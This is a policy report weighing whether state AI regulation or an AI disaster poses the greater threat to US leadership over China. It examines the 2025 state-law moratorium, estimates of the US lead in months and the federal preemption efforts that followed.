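# Is regulation or disaster the greater threat to US leadership in AI? The accelerationist reply examined

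## The claim, the warning it answers, and what "leadership" measures

A few American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have built the most capable AI systems, with Chinese developers some months behind. Keeping that lead is a stated aim of US policy. In January 2025 President Trump told his advisers to draw up a plan to sustain American dominance in AI, and the White House published it that July.

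Some people who work on AI safety and national security warn that a disaster could end the US lead in AI. A serious accident or attack involving AI on American soil, they say, would turn the public against the technology and bring harsh restrictions, and China would pull ahead while American firms struggled with them. Accelerationists, who want AI built and deployed as fast as possible and see delay as the main danger, reply that state laws, liability and safety mandates slow American firms more than any plausible accident would. This report calls the first argument the disaster warning and the second the regulation reply.

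### The disaster warning

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works on defense and technology, set out the warning in March 2025 in *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment*, which Just Security carried in full. In its four-step scenario, an AI system first causes large-scale harm, or helps someone cause it, in cybersecurity, critical infrastructure or biotechnology. The public, most of whom are already more concerned than excited about AI, then stops trusting the technology. Legislators respond with sweeping restrictions. Finally, American development stalls, and China overtakes the United States in the economic and military uses of AI. CNAS adds that the United States would also lose standing abroad, since other governments might turn to European rules or to Chinese methods of social control.

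The evidence comes from nuclear power. In the early 1970s more than half of Americans supported expanding it. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and by 1984 nearly two-thirds opposed expansion. CNAS cites a statistical analysis in which the accident is associated with a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide. It adds that countries were more than 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl in 1986 than before. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan halted its plans for new reactors and Germany eventually closed all 17 of its existing ones.

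These figures support the middle of the argument better than its end. People do turn against a technology after an accident, and governments do follow them. This is only an association, though, and reactor builders in those years also faced rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand. A bigger problem for the warning is that the 72 percent figure is worldwide. If an AI disaster in the United States worked the same way, it would slow the whole field, and the country could lose a great deal without losing its lead. The final step depends on China continuing while the United States stops. That is plausible, since Beijing answers less directly to public opinion, but the nuclear record does not establish it. Germany's response to an accident in Japan also suggests that American firms might face restrictions after a disaster abroad involving a Chinese model, which no American safety rule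 would have prevented.

Like the accelerationists, CNAS rejects "heavy-handed regulations that would cripple U.S. AI innovation." Its proposals are modest: government experts who can test powerful models, a central system for reporting AI incidents, and joint plans for responding to a crisis. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, restates the warning and goes a little further. It argues that because safeguards take time to develop, a government that waits for full evidence may get it from a catastrophe. It recommends that officials prepare a plan for mandatory testing in case voluntary arrangements fail.

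Both camps agree that the United States would lose its lead under harsh rules. In the CNAS account, a disaster would damage American leadership mainly by leading to such rules. The camps disagree about whether modest rules now make harsh rules later less likely, and about how much harm the modest rules do in the meantime. CNAS's proposals are all federal, so an accelerationist who objects only to state laws could accept every one of them.

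### The regulation reply and its versions

The accelerationist reply starts from the premise that the US lead over China is short. In June 2025 David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House's AI and crypto "czar", put China three to six months behind and warned against excessive regulation (Alper, 2025, *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*, Reuters). A few months of delay could erase a lead that small.

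Critics of regulation next argue that state laws are multiplying. *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness*, published in July 2025 by the free-market think tank R Street Institute, put the number of pending state and local AI measures at more than 1,000, with over 240 in California, New York, Colorado and Illinois. It also cited a survey of state proposals that found 57 definitions of AI or automated decision systems. Critics call this a patchwork because a firm that operates nationally would have to satisfy all the enacted versions at once. In their view, compliance work and the risk of lawsuits then take money and staff away from building products, especially at small firms, which have the fewest lawyers. China keeps advancing in the meantime, so they conclude that rules harm America more than accidents do.

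Two of these steps are weaker than they look. Pending bills bind nobody, so a count of 1,000 measures legislators' interest in AI much better than the burden on firms. The conclusion is also a comparison, and R Street addresses only one side of it. It calls the opportunity costs of state rules "massive" without estimating them, and mentions safety only as an "amorphous" concern of lawmakers. A *Foreign Affairs* article by Michael Horowitz and two co-authors, in a passage that the Atlantic Council quotes, does compare the two dangers. It judges the risk that competitors overtake a slow-moving United States to be larger than the risk of deadly accidents from moving too fast. The passage gives no derivation for this ranking, and it adds that the country must take safety seriously. Deriving the ranking would require comparing expected losses, meaning the probability of each harm multiplied by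 its size. Whether accelerationists leave rare catastrophes out of that calculation is a separate dispute.

People who make the accelerationist reply do not all have the same rules in mind. Vice President JD Vance gave a very broad version at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, saying that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" (quoted by R Street Institute). Egan and colleagues quote another line from Paris, about paralyzing one of the most promising technologies in generations. Vance named no state law or particular mandate in either line.

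Sacks has given several reasons the US might lose the AI race. In January 2026 he blamed national pessimism, as Bove (2026) reported for Fortune in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*. In March he wanted Congress to pass a single national framework and expected some Democrats to vote for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like* (2026). In July, a day after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released a strong model called Kimi K3, he wrote "This is how you lose the AI race". Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that his complaint that week was about bans on new data centers and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent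 safety tests, with penalties tied to global revenue. Sacks accepts some rules if they address risks "in a targeted way". He accuses companies that ask for more of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that benefit the firms they regulate, often by keeping competitors out.

Others focus on state laws. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, championed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate struck out in July 2025. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz speaks for startups, or "Little Tech", and would rather have the law punish harmful uses of AI than govern how companies build models. Trade associations such as the US Chamber of Commerce complain mostly about the number of differing state laws.

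These versions call for different remedies. One national rule, even a strict one, would resolve the complaint about the patchwork. Uniformity would not resolve the complaint about pre-approval of models, because a federal pre-approval requirement would, on Sacks's account, still be ruinous. Vance's version would count against both the patchwork and the federal requirement. Anyone who holds the reply therefore needs to say whether fifty mild and differing laws are worse than a single demanding one, which the slogan about losing the race does not address.

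### Preemption and the two kinds of state law

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law on the same matter. The R Street Institute points to precedents in airlines, transportation and telecommunications. It also cites the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which it credits with clearing the way for online commerce to grow.

Congress can preempt state AI laws in several ways. It can write a federal standard that displaces every state law on the subject. It can set a federal minimum that displaces weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones in place, which is called floor preemption. Or it can impose a moratorium, a fixed period in which states may not pass or enforce AI laws, with or without a federal standard to replace them. A moratorium without a federal standard would leave firms subject to less law than any of the alternatives.

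*AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, from the legal research institute LawAI, considers which state laws Congress should preempt and what federal framework should replace them. It argues that Congress should preempt fairly narrow categories of state law over a period of years, in response to what states actually do, because the United States has never settled authority over an important new technology in any other way. On this view, a single sweeping statute would be unprecedented, and R Street's precedents look more like episodes in a long back-and-forth.

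The state laws at issue fall into two kinds, which much of the public argument confuses. Frontier safety laws apply only to the few developers of the most powerful models and are meant to prevent catastrophic harm. California and New York were considering such laws in mid-2025. Automated-decision laws govern the use of AI in decisions about people, such as hiring or lending, and apply to many ordinary firms. Colorado passed one in May 2024. It applies a disparate-impact standard, under which using a system can be illegal if it disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally. Governor Jared Polis, who signed it, said it would create a "complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI" and asked Congress to preempt it.

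Polis's phrase distinguishes developers from deployers, a distinction such laws depend on. A developer builds a model, and a deployer uses one in its own business, as a bank does when it screens loan applicants with software it bought. Frontier safety laws apply only to developers, and to very few of them. Automated-decision laws apply to both groups, but most of the firms they affect are deployers.

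The two kinds of law can therefore affect American leadership only in different ways. A frontier safety law that delays a leading model directly narrows the American lead over Chinese models, though the firms it binds are also among those best able to pay for compliance. An automated-decision law may slow a bank's or an employer's adoption of AI, which somewhat reduces productivity and developers' revenue, but it does not make the best American model any worse. Most of the small firms that R Street worries about do not compete with Moonshot. An accelerationist can fairly answer that wide adoption is itself a form of leadership, but whether it counts depends on how one measures leadership.

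### How analysts measure the lead

One way to measure leadership is to count resources, and by that measure the US lead is very large. Egan and colleagues note that in 2024 American companies released almost twice as many notable models as Chinese companies, that private AI investment in the US was $109.1 billion, almost 12 times China's, and that the US houses 74.4 percent of the world's computing power.

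The political argument, however, is about the lead in months, meaning how long ago the best American models had the abilities that the best Chinese models have now. This unit suits the dispute because delays are also measured in months. Analysts have to estimate the lead from test scores, and their methods differ.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure the gap between the US and China on a given day, Epoch takes the best Chinese score and counts back to the last day when the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to December 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

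The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, gives equal weight to five domains, and checks when American models reached a given ability. On this method CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model of April 2026, performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The tests that DeepSeek itself chose to report put the same model level with American systems only two months old.

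The choice of tests explains the difference. On one set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI had committed to its set of tests beforehand, which is a reason to trust its figure over DeepSeek's.

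The measured gap between Chinese and American models can depend on which tasks are counted, even when one laboratory tests a single model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June 2026, matched an American model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 on cyber tasks, which are gaps of about six months and four months.

Some widely cited figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, not countries. Developers publish the parameters of open-weight models, so anyone can download and run them, but keep closed models on their own servers. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed, so this gap resembles the one between China and the US. The two can differ,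 though, because Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only as a paid service and OpenAI has released open models.

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and reported that they perform like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to 10 months through most of 2025. The lower end of the new range comes from 70 short tasks, and the upper end from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. AISI also says that readers cannot infer anything about other abilities from these results. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a newer finding of a six-to-seven-month gap on cyber tasks, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

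| Estimate | What it compares | Abilities | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks, June 2025 | Chinese and American models; no published method | Unspecified | 3–6 |
| Sacks, June 2026 | China and the US; no published method | Unspecified | 6–9 |
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Best Chinese and American models | Index of many tests | 7 on average (4–14) |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | Five domains | About 8 |
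| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Open and closed models of any country | Index of many tests | 4 on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open models and the closed frontier | Cyber only | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models | Cyber only | 6–7 |

The difference between Sacks's six to nine months and Epoch's four therefore does not establish that the lead shrank. Converting scores to months adds more uncertainty. Models arrive in jumps, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, so an analyst gets different answers by comparing the trailing model with the next one above it, the next one below it, or a smooth line through them all. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private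 tests may overstate the gap, because they often reach open models through outside hosts that may run them badly.

Different tests of the same model can give very different pictures of the American lead, as Kimi K3 shows. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the lead gone after K3 beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in blind comparisons of website code. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated network attack, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. On a set of 41 real software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the strongest models did so on 20 on average. Both findings can be true because they cover different tasks, and neither measures the American lead in general.

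These figures are also an imperfect way to judge regulation because they track released models. A company that holds back a finished model, whether for a regulator or for its own reasons, loses ground on these measures each day even though its engineers can do what they could before. The loss becomes real if the delay also stops work on the next model or if customers go elsewhere.

Sacks's own estimates don't fit his argument well. In June 2025 he put China three to six months behind the US. TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models* reported the White House's clarification that he meant models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind. A year later he put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Moriarty (2026) in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. Taken literally, the two estimates imply that the lead grew over a year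 that began with the Senate's refusal to stop state AI laws, but they are not reliable enough to show this, because he gave no method for either and described K3 as at or near the frontier five weeks after the second.

If the gap is closing, the cause is unsettled. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, accepts in *An open letter to David Sacks* that China is catching up but denies that American regulation is the reason. Axios mentions two other possible causes: smuggled Nvidia chips, and distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, which Anthropic has accused Moonshot of doing. Chips, export controls and electricity also affect the lead, and in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

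## The ten-year moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 supporters of the regulation reply tried to write it into law. For seven weeks Congress considered barring every state from regulating AI for ten years, and the backers' main reason was the race with China. They had to draft a text and defend it in public, so the episode shows fairly clearly what they wanted and how much evidence they had.

### From the hearing to the vote

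The idea surfaced at a Senate hearing on 8 May. Cruz chaired it, and all four witnesses came from industry: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, and Brad Smith of Microsoft (Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, 2025). Fortune (2025) described the senators as largely friendly. In his last question, Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support "a 10-year learning period on states issuing comprehensive AI regulation" or some other form of preemption. Altman said he was not sure what a learning period meant.

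Three days later, late on a Sunday night, the House Energy and Commerce Committee published the text of a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. It took up a few lines in Section 43201 of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the package that carried much of Trump's domestic agenda. Nextgov's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation* (2025) reported that Democrats on the committee attacked the provision immediately. Section 43201, which the *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* reprints, also gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems. The House narrowly passed the package on 22 May.

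The moratorium was harder to pass in the Senate, where Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets a bill pass with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The Byrd Rule keeps provisions that have little to do with the budget out of such bills. A ban on state AI laws neither raises nor spends money, so Cruz linked his version to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a fund of about $42 billion for extending internet service.

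Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, traces how the moratorium changed between drafts. Cruz's first version mentioned BEAD only in passing and would have bound states whether or not they took the money. After the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on what the rules allow, raised concerns, Cruz tied enforcement more closely to the funding. This led to a dispute over whether a state that kept its AI laws would lose a share of $500 million in new funds or access to the entire program. Alvarez thought the revised text probably put access to the entire program at risk, and IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, reported that this reading was likely to add to Republican opposition.

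Cruz then agreed on a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. It cut the ban to five years and exempted child-safety laws and laws protecting a person's voice and likeness, unless they unduly burdened AI. Blackburn soon turned against it. "This provision could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives," she said, and she said Congress should pass its own child-safety and privacy laws before it blocked state laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium, and Trump signed the rest of the package three days later.

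### Which laws it would have stopped

The House text barred states and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, as PolitiFact reported. Because the ban applied to enforcement, it covered existing laws as well as new ones. Goodwin's *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, listed existing laws in California, Colorado, New York, Illinois and Utah that the ban would have displaced.

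The exceptions were narrower than they first appear. States could still have enforced laws that removed obstacles to AI or sped up its adoption, and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. For example, they could have enforced a general ban on fraud, but perhaps not a ban specifically on fraud by chatbot. The House version also exempted criminal laws. Cruz's first Senate version dropped that exemption, which Alvarez considered one of its worst faults.

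O'Donoghue (2025) worked out in *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse* how the moratorium would have affected particular laws. The table combines her readings with those of Alvarez and of state legislators IAPP interviewed.

| State measure | What it does | Likely effect of the moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Forbids unauthorized AI copies of a person's voice or likeness | Unenforceable (O’Donoghue) |
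| Wisconsin's 2023 law on political advertising | Requires disclosure of AI-generated content | Unenforceable (O’Donoghue) |
| Utah's Senate Bill 149 | Requires some disclosures of AI use and sets civil liability | Possibly unenforceable (O’Donoghue) |
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | Bans "addictive" social media feeds | Possibly unenforceable (O’Donoghue) |
| Utah's House Bill 238 | Extends the definition of child sexual abuse material to AI images | Safe under the House text, at risk under the Senate's (Alvarez) |
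| Minnesota's privacy law | Regulates profiling in important decisions about consumers | Disputed (IAPP) |
| State working groups on AI | Study the technology and possible rules | Spared (O’Donoghue) |

The Minnesota dispute shows how hard the moratorium would have been to apply. Steve Elkins, the Democrat who wrote that law, expected the moratorium to block its profiling provisions, although they never mention artificial intelligence. Companies profile consumers with methods ranging from simple regression to neural networks, and Elkins doubted a court could draw a line between them. Collin Walke, a former Oklahoma legislator, thought existing privacy laws would survive. Private parties as well as the federal government could have sued to enforce the moratorium, according to Alvarez, so many such disputes would have gone to court.

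None of the measures in the table regulates how laboratories train or test models, so they could threaten American leadership only by slowing the adoption of AI. Cruz counted slower adoption as a threat because he defined American dominance as dependent on "innovation and adoption". But that definition makes almost any rule about AI a threat to the lead, so his argument needs evidence that rules like these slow adoption enough to matter.

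### The case for it

Cruz argued mostly from history. He relied on the same two 1990s internet laws that R Street cites, and told the hearing that Europe had regulated heavily and fallen behind. He concluded that the United States "cannot allow regulation, even the supposedly benign kind ..."

The 1998 precedent, the Internet Tax Freedom Act, is weaker than Cruz suggested. O'Donoghue gives its original length as three years, not the ten Cruz claimed, and it stopped states only from imposing certain taxes. The 2025 text would have suspended state rules on almost every use of AI. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a frontier safety bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but Cruz said it had been "overwhelmingly defeated" and cited it as an example of states copying Europe. Brookings' *States are legislating AI but a moratorium could stall their progress* adds that Virginia's Republican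 governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a bill on algorithmic discrimination because it might dampen innovation, and that the sponsor of a broad Texas bill rewrote it to focus on government agencies. States were already blocking or narrowing the bills that accelerationists feared most. An accelerationist could fairly reply that a veto protects the industry only until the next bill, and that firms cannot plan around one governor's judgment.

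Cruz asked Altman how harmful it would be to require government approval before companies release models, and Altman said it "would be disastrous". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, noted that this was a change from 2023, when Altman told senators that a federal agency should license the most powerful models. When Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, asked about a patchwork of state rules, he said it would be "quite bad" and that he could hardly imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". Intrator said that a company that builds an expensive data center in one state could be stuck with it if the state later passes a law limiting its use.

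These answers support a single federal approach, but the House text contained no federal approach at all. All four witnesses endorsed one, and Smith even wanted the federal government to lead on "product safety and pre-release reviews". Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, pointed out that nobody on his side was proposing European-style preapproval, and Altman told him that self-regulation was not enough and that "some policy is good". Accounts of what the industry had asked for beforehand differ in the same way. Alvarez found that large AI companies and their trade associations requested preemption in their submissions to the White House, while O'Donoghue found that the big technology companies had not requested a moratorium. Both can be right, since a company may want one set of federal rules without having asked for a moratorium that provides none.

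Nobody at the hearing estimated how much delay state AI laws were causing. Smith did give figures for a federal delay, saying that Microsoft usually gets its state and local permits for a data center in six to nine months, while the federal wetlands permit often takes 18 to 24. He also said that most American firms of any size handle differing privacy laws by following the European rules everywhere, because it is more efficient than keeping several systems. Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, made a similar point at an IAPP meeting, calling state privacy laws "not ideal" but "manageable".

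This testimony makes fifty separate compliance programs seem less likely, but it also suggests the best argument for preemption. If firms follow the strictest rule everywhere, one large state can in effect set policy for the whole country, and voters in the other 49 have no say. Rossen worried less about privacy than about frontier models, where he doubted that states would converge and thought that conflicting rules would be "really damaging". Colorado and Utah require different disclosures, and O’Donoghue accepts that handling both costs a startup proportionately much more. However, she knew of no case in which obeying one state's AI law meant breaking another's.

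### The case against it

Opposition to the moratorium crossed party lines. O'Donoghue counted attorneys general from 40 states against it. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, promised to do everything he could to kill it, and the House Freedom Caucus, which had just helped pass the package, wanted the provision taken out. In late June, 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas asked congressional leaders to remove it.

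Their main objection was that the moratorium would remove state protections without replacing them. Tom Kemp, who runs California's privacy agency, and six attorneys general warned the Senate of "a regulatory vacuum that benefits AI developers at the expense of privacy rights". Kemp said he would accept floor preemption if the floor were high. Giovanni Capriglione, the Republican who sponsored the Texas bill, doubted that Congress would fill the gap, because it had long failed to pass complicated technology laws. Child-safety advocates had the same worry about chatbots and social media, and Blackburn's statement shows that the moratorium lost its most useful ally over it.

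Opponents also disliked the length of the ban. Alvarez noted that large language models did not exist ten years before the vote. Legislators in 2015 could not have written a sensible rule for the technology of 2025, and she saw no reason to expect slower change in the next decade.

### Whether anyone weighed a disaster

Cruz spoke of disaster only when describing a Chinese victory in AI, which he called "catastrophic" after the hearing, according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. In his opening statement, he criticized the Biden administration for an executive order that had "cast AI as dangerous and opaque".

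Altman and Smith mentioned large dangers, but they kept them apart from their answers about state law. Altman's written statement said that advanced AI would not reach its potential unless it was safe, and he told John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, that it called for "humility and some caution". Smith spoke of stopping people from using a model to create a pandemic or a nuclear weapon, but he was answering a question about chip exports, where he thought such dangers justified government controls. Neither man explained who would guard against these dangers in the United States if states could not and Congress did not.

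Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, came closest to the disaster warning. She wanted rules so that AI "does not get stymied or set backward" by scams or by people who want to do harm. This is close to the CNAS argument, though scams are much less serious than an attack on a power grid. Fetterman mentioned Three Mile Island, the accident on which CNAS relies most, because his family had evacuated in 1979. He now supports nuclear power and was asking whether Microsoft's plan to buy electricity from the reopened plant would raise household bills. His example suggests that support for a technology can recover after an accident, but the plant's revival came more than four decades later, and both camps measure the AI race in months.

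The moratorium's opponents also mostly left out catastrophe. The attorneys general wrote about privacy, bias and deepfakes. O'Donoghue argued that unchecked harms make people suspicious of a technology, a milder version of the disaster warning. Alvarez noted that industry leaders expected human-level AI within the decade the ban would have covered. Neither estimated the chance of a disaster or its effect on the American lead. Yet the text would have suspended any frontier safety law a state passed, and Congress came close to adopting it after a debate about deepfakes, children and startups.

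### A thousand bills

Supporters of the moratorium relied heavily on the figure of 1,000 bills, which R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* gave for the first five months of 2025. Goodwin told clients that the ban would preempt more than 1,000 pending bills. A Lawfare article used the figure to argue that state rules would undermine competition with China.

The number is about right as a count of bills. *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, used a list from the National Conference of State Legislatures to count 1,134 bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, with at least one law in 40 states. CCIA presents these as figures for the year, but the list dates from 10 July, so it omits bills that governors signed later. A press count found about 75 laws enacted by mid-year.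 The dates are close, so the two counts probably use different definitions of an AI law.

Four states under Republican control passed almost a third of the laws in CCIA's own table, which does not fit the usual account of which states are responsible. Texas enacted 12, North Dakota and Utah ten each, and Montana nine. Legislators in California, New York, Colorado and Illinois, the states R Street had warned about, introduced 247 of the bills and enacted 12. The number of laws is a poor measure of their importance, though, and Colorado's single act on automated decisions probably matters more to business than all ten of North Dakota's.

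CCIA calls all 131 laws regulatory. Adler (2025), in *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills*, examined that kind of claim for the bills. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, found that roughly 40 percent of the supposed AI bills were not really about AI. Of the remainder, about 90 percent put no specific requirements on developers, and some of them helped the industry. About 80 percent of state bills never become law. Applied to 1,000 bills, his percentages give

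1,000 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 60

bills that would bind developers, and about 12 laws if these passed at the ordinary rate. Adler's proportions are rough and he had a side in the argument. But the Consumer Federation of America (2025) cites a similar judgment from Dean Ball, then an official in Trump's own science office, who thought that only a few dozen of the bills were substantive regulation.

The other bills and laws cover many subjects. The ACLU (2026) used a computer model to sort AI bills by theme and found that many state bills dealt with generative AI or set up task forces. In a letter to Congress on 3 June, state legislators said the laws they had enacted covered consumer transparency, government purchases of technology, patients and artists. New Hampshire and Oregon restricted police use of live facial recognition and similar tools. Whatever their merits, most of these laws would matter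 little to a company training a frontier model.

The small number does not settle the question, because a single law can bind every leading developer, as SB 1047 would have if Newsom had signed it. Accelerationists would do better to argue about the few bills that matter than to cite the thousand. The main uncertainty about those few is whether states will agree with one another. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out shortly after the vote that very different frontier bills could produce the patchwork that the moratorium's supporters feared, while similar ones could become the basis for a national standard. One of the new bills, from a Republican in Michigan, would have required transparency and outside audits. The total number of bills has kept growing. *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws* reports one tally of more than 1,500 under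 consideration in 2026.

### What the vote does and does not show

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it. The margin is weak evidence that nearly the whole Senate rejected the regulation reply, because Cruz himself voted to strike the moratorium once the compromise had collapsed.

Alvarez, who was glad the moratorium failed, warns against treating its defeat as a rejection on principle. She says it failed because Cruz's staff had to adapt it to the budget rules, which produced vague language and the confusion over broadband money. Her judgment carries some weight because she has no reason to play down her own side's victory. It also fits the procedure, since a moratorium would need 60 votes outside reconciliation, and its backers therefore had good reason to accept an awkward text.

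Drafting cannot be the whole explanation, because better wording about broadband would not have satisfied Hawley, the governors and the attorneys general, who objected to what the moratorium would do. Blackburn would not block state laws "until" Congress had passed federal ones, which leaves her free to support preemption that comes with a federal standard. The witnesses in May had endorsed that kind of proposal, but the Senate never voted on one. By November 2025 House Republican leaders were considering using the annual defense bill for another attempt.

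## Federal attempts to override state AI laws since November 2025

House Republican leaders failed to get preemption into the defense bill, the second major bill Congress had kept it out of in 2025. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 instead on 11 December. An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal a state's law, as Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, pointed out four days later. Over the next year, the administration therefore used lawsuits, broadband money and agency statements against particular state laws, and asked Congress for a statute.

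### What the order claims

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is the closest thing to an official statement of the regulation reply. Trump writes that to win the race with America's adversaries, its AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He complains that state laws create "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which makes compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. He also objects that these laws increasingly require firms to "embed ideological bias within models" and sometimes regulate conduct outside the state's borders.

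Trump cites no compliance cost, no delayed model and no firm that closed or moved. The only figure he gives is the "trillions of dollars of investments" that he credits to his removal of federal barriers. Companies committed that money in a year when the states enacted more than a hundred AI laws. A defender of the order could reasonably answer that Colorado's act, the one Trump worried about most, had not yet taken effect, but that would make the harm a prediction.

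The patchwork complaint is also overstated. State-by-state regulation would produce 50 regimes only if every state legislated and no two agreed, yet Trump says it does so "by definition". His only example for the complaint about bias is Colorado's act, which he says "may even force AI models to produce false results" so that a system avoids unequal effects on protected groups. That act regulated automated decisions, so even if Trump read it correctly, the harm he describes is to the accuracy of hiring or lending software, and he does not explain how it would slow a laboratory in San Francisco. He never mentions the possibility of a serious accident, and the word "safety" occurs only once in the order, in a phrase about protecting children.

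### Lawsuits, broadband money and the FTC

The order gave the Attorney General 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The task force may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. The Commerce Secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. Any state on the list would lose its unspent share of BEAD, the broadband fund that Cruz had used for the moratorium, but this time the threat covered only "non-deployment" funds, the money left over from building networks. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state rules.

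Commerce also had to explain the broadband condition in a public notice. The order required the notice to describe how differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects, although nobody had yet asked officials to measure that harm.

These measures have produced little so far. Broadband Breakfast reported in June 2026 that the administration's push had stalled in the courts (*AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*). Colorado's attorney general had threatened to sue over the order, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, including two Republicans, had opposed the Federal Communications Commission's part in it.

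The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, had until 11 March to issue a policy statement on AI. It voted 2 to 0 on 1 July to seek comments on a draft. The legal theory is that a state law against algorithmic discrimination may require a developer to change a model's truthful answers. Such a law would require companies to deceive consumers, which federal law forbids, so federal law would override it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the draft treats a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

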